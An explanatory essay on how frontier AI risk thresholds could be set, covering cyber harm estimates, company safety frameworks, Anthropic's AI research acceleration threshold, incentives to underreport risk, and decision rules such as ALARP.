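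Those costs also fall on different people. Suppose a three-month delay would let a company remove a risk of disaster. The delay would cost the company $100 million in profit and its customers another $100 million in lost benefits. A disaster would do $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile for everyone together if the risk is above 2%, but for the company alone only if it is above 10%. At a risk of 5%, a company that counted only its own losses would release the system without waiting, although the expected total loss would be $500 million from the release and only $200 million from the delay.

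For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that companies should set limits only until regulators do.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold limits the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm from an activity. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack without human help. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, while regulators in older industries often set risk thresholds as numbers. Koessler and colleagues collect several:

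| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | Accident that kills 10 people | One in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | Accident that kills 100 people | One in 10 million per year |
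| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above one in a billion per year |

The last two limits differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths, so copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle what the limit for AI should be. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs, and few worked them out from costs and benefits. The Dutch rule gives extra weight to large accidents, since an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times as rare. If every death counted equally, ten times as rare would be enough.

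Koessler and colleagues say any such limit depends on three judgments: how to weigh the activity's benefits against its harms, how much to spend on reducing the risk, and how many false alarms to accept for each miss. They recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm would be serious and irreversible.

They would prefer to base decisions directly on risk, but consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to check. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. If experts expect one attempt every five years, the model may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 0.5 percentage points. The company would then set its capability threshold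 at the test results where experts expect the model to help that much.

The capability threshold goes out of date if the world changes. For example, if attackers tried once a year instead of once every five years, the same model would add five times as much risk with the same test results.

### Putting a price on cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to derive limits that every company could share. For each type of attack, they calculate expected harm as:

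Expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Subtracting the harm that would occur without AI gives the harm due to the model.

They apply the formula to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as if anyone could use it through a public service. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, and assume that the model would lead to additional attacks of ten types:

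| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large organizations | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Seven other types | | | | $21.7 billion |
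| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, SB 53. To get below that figure, safeguards would have to cut the harm to less than 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public access would cause. They guess that restricting the model to vetted customers would cut the harm to $0.32 billion, but no measurements support that guess.

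Most of the other inputs are also the researchers' own assumptions. The 60% in the ransomware row comes from a simulated company network, where the model completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages of an attack gives 8.4% instead, which would reduce that row to $1.7 billion. The calculation also leaves out any help the model gives existing attackers. If it raised their success rate against large organizations from 50% to 60%, ransomware alone would cost another $20 billion.

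These changes wouldn't bring the total close to $1 billion. Even if cybercrime damage is $100 billion a year, the low end of the range, the total is $13.6 billion. But a company can't use the calculation to decide which models need safeguards. About 73% of the harm comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, and under the same assumptions a model that never completed the simulated attack would still cause $49.9 billion of harm.

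Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed capability threshold separately. It would trigger safeguards when a model's success rate on the full simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, because no model had completed the attack before 2026. Under their proposed statistical test, a single success is enough. How often this rule misses a capable model depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail every attempt in 60% of ten-attempt tests, but in only 10% of 45-attempt tests. Choosing the number of attempts therefore involves judging how serious a miss would be.

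The dollar calculation also counts the harm from attackers but not the cost of a false alarm, which is the benefit other users would lose if the company withheld the model. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge one such benefit, help to defenders, and show that $18.25 billion of harm would remain even if better defenses cancelled out all the low-skill attacks. A company could still reasonably ask how that harm compares with the value of the model's other uses. Comparing the harm with the $1 billion limit doesn't settle this, particularly since SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident and the calculation adds up a year of mostly small ones.

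### Why biology has no such number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but decline to produce an estimate. Police reports and insurance claims provide some evidence about how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the typical harm from past cases. Experts can guess at these values, but they have no record of attacks to correct their guesses against.

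Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Some cover only the knowledge needed for planning, where models already score near the maximum. The most relevant are Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people write laboratory protocols. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company published no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. Other researchers can't repeat the trials.

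Better planning may also add little to the overall risk. If an attack requires several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage once the earlier ones have succeeded. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and then a 1% chance of completing the practical work, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 1%, but one that raised the chance of completing the practical work to 5% would raise the overall chance to 2.5%. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is already weakening the practical barriers.

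They do describe the rule they would use if experts supplied the missing estimates. It would trigger safeguards when the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in an attack's chance of success exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling. With that level, a company would act if there were more than a 10% probability that the model at least doubled the attack's chance of success. That is the right rule for someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of percentile sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so a regulator who preferred another ratio could choose a different percentile.

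### What companies and laws commit to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. None of the companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Several did describe the severity of the harm they wanted to prevent:

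| Source | Severity of harm | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Not stated |
| Meta | Described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |
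| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not stated |

Without a probability, these severities don't imply a decision threshold. A company that accepts a 1% chance of thousands of deaths and one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance could both adopt OpenAI's definition. The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also don't specify how much worse a miss would be than a needless delay.

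Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies, and some companies may be more careful in practice than their policies suggest. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they graded. The April 2026 version calls for "a compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams, but doesn't define a significant increase.

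When a company is unsure what a model can do, its choice of safeguards sometimes shows which error it considers worse. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help novices create known biological threats, but it still applied the safeguards for models with that ability. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. Both companies evidently thought a miss would be worse than a false alarm, though neither said by how much.

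Some policies allow a company to relax its standards if a competitor does so first. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded said the company might reduce its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single decision, because delaying a release prevents less harm if attackers can use another model. But Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also count the risks they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A shared limit would help prevent this.

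Neither the EU AI Act's Code of Practice nor SB 53 yet sets an acceptable probability of disaster. The Act calls for measures that take account of the severity and probability of risks. Companies can show that they comply with it by signing the Code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Because these fines punish companies for breaking their own commitments, they also give companies a reason to keep those commitments vague.

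### Observed or expected

Anthropic's policy has one nearly numerical threshold. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is plausibly responsible.

The words "or expects" matter because a company that waits to observe the doubling can act only after it has happened. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day before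 the filing, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its new model Mythos 5.2, which concluded that this model hadn't met the threshold but called the conclusion uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the assessment concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

Three months earlier, in its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

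METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and had plausibly already crossed its warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. Anthropic might therefore have crossed the threshold without much danger, as one would expect of a threshold meant to give early warning.

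An estimate of 1.97 is only weak evidence that the true factor is below 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own estimate for October was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If that is a 90% range and the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about half. Someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when that chance reaches 10%. With uncertainty of this size, that would happen at a central estimate of about 1.4, well below 1.97.

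Anterola and colleagues propose a much less sensitive threshold for all companies, which requires progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They chose it because it resembles OpenAI's, the least demanding of the existing company thresholds. They also argue that it is equivalent in one respect to Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate for a year, since both amount to 12 months of extra progress.

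But the two rules treat other cases differently. Progress at three times the normal rate would produce 12 months of extra progress in half a year, but could continue indefinitely without reaching the proposed threshold. By April 2026, Anthropic's models had improved at 2.66 times the earlier rate on the index that Anterola and colleagues use, well short of the threshold. The researchers also note that their measure is backward-looking, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help. They see this as a reason for every company to accept the rule, which reduces false alarms but gives later warnings.

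### The reward for a low estimate

Companies have reasons to report low risks, although the gap between the public and private versions of the August report doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a release depends on the estimated risk staying below a threshold, a company can exploit the uncertainty in its estimates to get the result it wants. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but gives it more reason to lower the estimate.

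Scoring a company's risk estimates does little to stop it from underreporting risk to meet a deployment limit, because a low estimate scores better until a disaster happens. Suppose a company believes that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the limit is 0.5%, so it reports 0.4%. Over ten independent releases like this, there is a 90% chance that no disaster will occur and the company will score better than if it had reported 1% each time.

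Honest reporting still earns the best expected score, but the company also cares about profit. Suppose the release is worth $100 million to the company, and a regulator charges it in proportion to its log score. Reporting 0.4% instead of 1% worsens the expected score by about 0.0032, so the charge would have to be at least $31 billion per point to cancel the gain from releasing. After a disaster, the company would then owe about $29 billion more than if it had reported 1%. Under the Brier score, it would have to owe about $33 billion more. Few companies could pay that much, and SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

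Competition adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Securities filings can also encourage candor, because investors may sue a company that hides an important risk. This may be partly why Anthropic announced the threshold crossing in one.

A more practical solution is to stop the decision from depending on the company's own estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. Different assessors could each estimate one step of a possible attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular total. This works only if the assessors don't depend on the company for future work and someone competent combines their estimates.

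An outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. But Anthropic has kept some control over what reviewers publish. It had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

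Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

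### Expected harm, fixed limits or precaution?

A regulator with an honest estimate of the risk still has to choose a rule for acting on it. Suppose releasing a system could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and a delay costing $200 million would remove the risk. An expected-harm rule favors delay if the probability of disaster is above 0.2%, the ratio of the two costs. A fixed limit forbids any release with a risk above a set level, here 0.01%, whatever the benefits. A strict precautionary rule forbids release until the company can rule out a disaster.

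| Estimated risk | Expected loss from releasing now | Expected-harm rule | Fixed limit of 0.01% | Strict precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Release | Delay | Delay |
| 0.005% | $5 million | Release | Release | Delay |

If the estimates are right, the expected-harm rule costs the least on average. In the middle row, the fixed limit and strict precaution each cost $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. In the last row, strict precaution costs $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. These costs are real if the system would have helped to develop medicines or find security flaws, even though nobody can identify the people it would have helped.

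The stricter rules look better when the estimates may be too low. Suppose the company reports a risk of 0.1% but the true risk might be 1%. Delaying is then worthwhile if there is more than an 11% chance that the higher figure is right. A regulator who suspects that companies understate their risks therefore has good reason to set a limit below 0.2%. But if an independent estimate already averages over these possibilities, it will exceed 0.2% whenever that chance is above 11%. The expected-harm rule will then also lead to a delay, and adding a safety margin to the estimate would count the same doubt twice.

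Fixed limits are also easier to state in advance and harder to dispute afterwards, since nobody has to estimate the benefits of each release. Their weakness is that evaluators can't check such low probabilities against experience. Aviation has a large record of flights, but an AI company would need about 30,000 independent releases without a disaster to show from the record alone that the risk of a release is below one in 10,000. In practice, whoever enforces the limit has to rely on the same uncertain models as someone who calculates expected harm.

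Strict precaution makes the most sense when the harm could be irreversible and has no obvious upper limit, because a fat tail can make the average loss much larger than $100 billion. Even then, the benefit of a delay depends on how much the safeguards improve during it. If the new safeguards would remove only a tenth of the risk, the decision threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%. If nobody improves the safeguards, the delay mostly postpones the harm.

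Many industries combine these approaches. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") system, risks above a set limit are unacceptable at any price. In a band below that limit, a company must reduce risks until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If "grossly" means ten times, the company should spend up to $10 to prevent each dollar of expected harm. This lowers the decision threshold to a tenth of its usual value, from 0.2% to 0.02% in the example above.

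For AI, this combination seems better than any of the three rules alone. A fixed upper limit doesn't depend on a company's estimate of its own product's benefits, while the middle band accounts for the cost of delay. Regulators would still have to choose the limits and define "grossly". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists risk acceptance and deployment decisions among the field's unsolved problems.

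### What an audit should record

A later audit can be fair only if the company records its reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. The auditor needs a probability, with a range, that a defined event will happen by a given date. A rating of "low" isn't enough, because almost any result is compatible with it.

| Recorded at the time of the decision | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|
| Probability, event, deadline and range | How the estimate compares with the outcome and with other forecasts |
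| Size of the possible harm and cost of delay | Whether the decision followed from the estimate |
| Assumptions about safeguards | Whether an error came from the model or from its protections |
| Full evidence, with a sealed copy held by a regulator | Whether the public version left out important doubts |
| Outside estimates made before the release | Whether the company's figure was unusually low |

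Assumptions about safeguards can matter as much as the model's abilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The company then revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who saw only the old rating couldn't tell whether the company had misjudged the model or overlooked a fault in the filters.

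An auditor also shouldn't judge an estimate only by whether a disaster followed. A disaster after an estimate of 0.1% is some evidence, but not proof, that the estimate was too low. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the audit should include releases that weren't followed by a disaster as well as those that were.

Releases that pass without a disaster provide little evidence about rare disasters, but companies could also forecast more frequent events, such as whether outsiders will get past a model's filters within 90 days. If a company gives a 5% chance to each of 40 such events, about two should happen. If ten do, the auditor has good reason to distrust the company's confidence in its filters well before anyone is harmed. Estimating how likely a breach is to lead to a catastrophe would still require judgment.

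False alarms, in which a company withholds a model that would have been safe, are harder to audit than misses. A weather forecaster learns whether frost came even if the orchard owner lit the heaters, but when a company withholds a model, nobody sees what it would have done. The best available evidence comes from a competitor releasing a similar model without the safeguards, or from the company releasing its own after a delay. An auditor who doesn't look for that evidence will find some of the misses but almost none of the needless delays.
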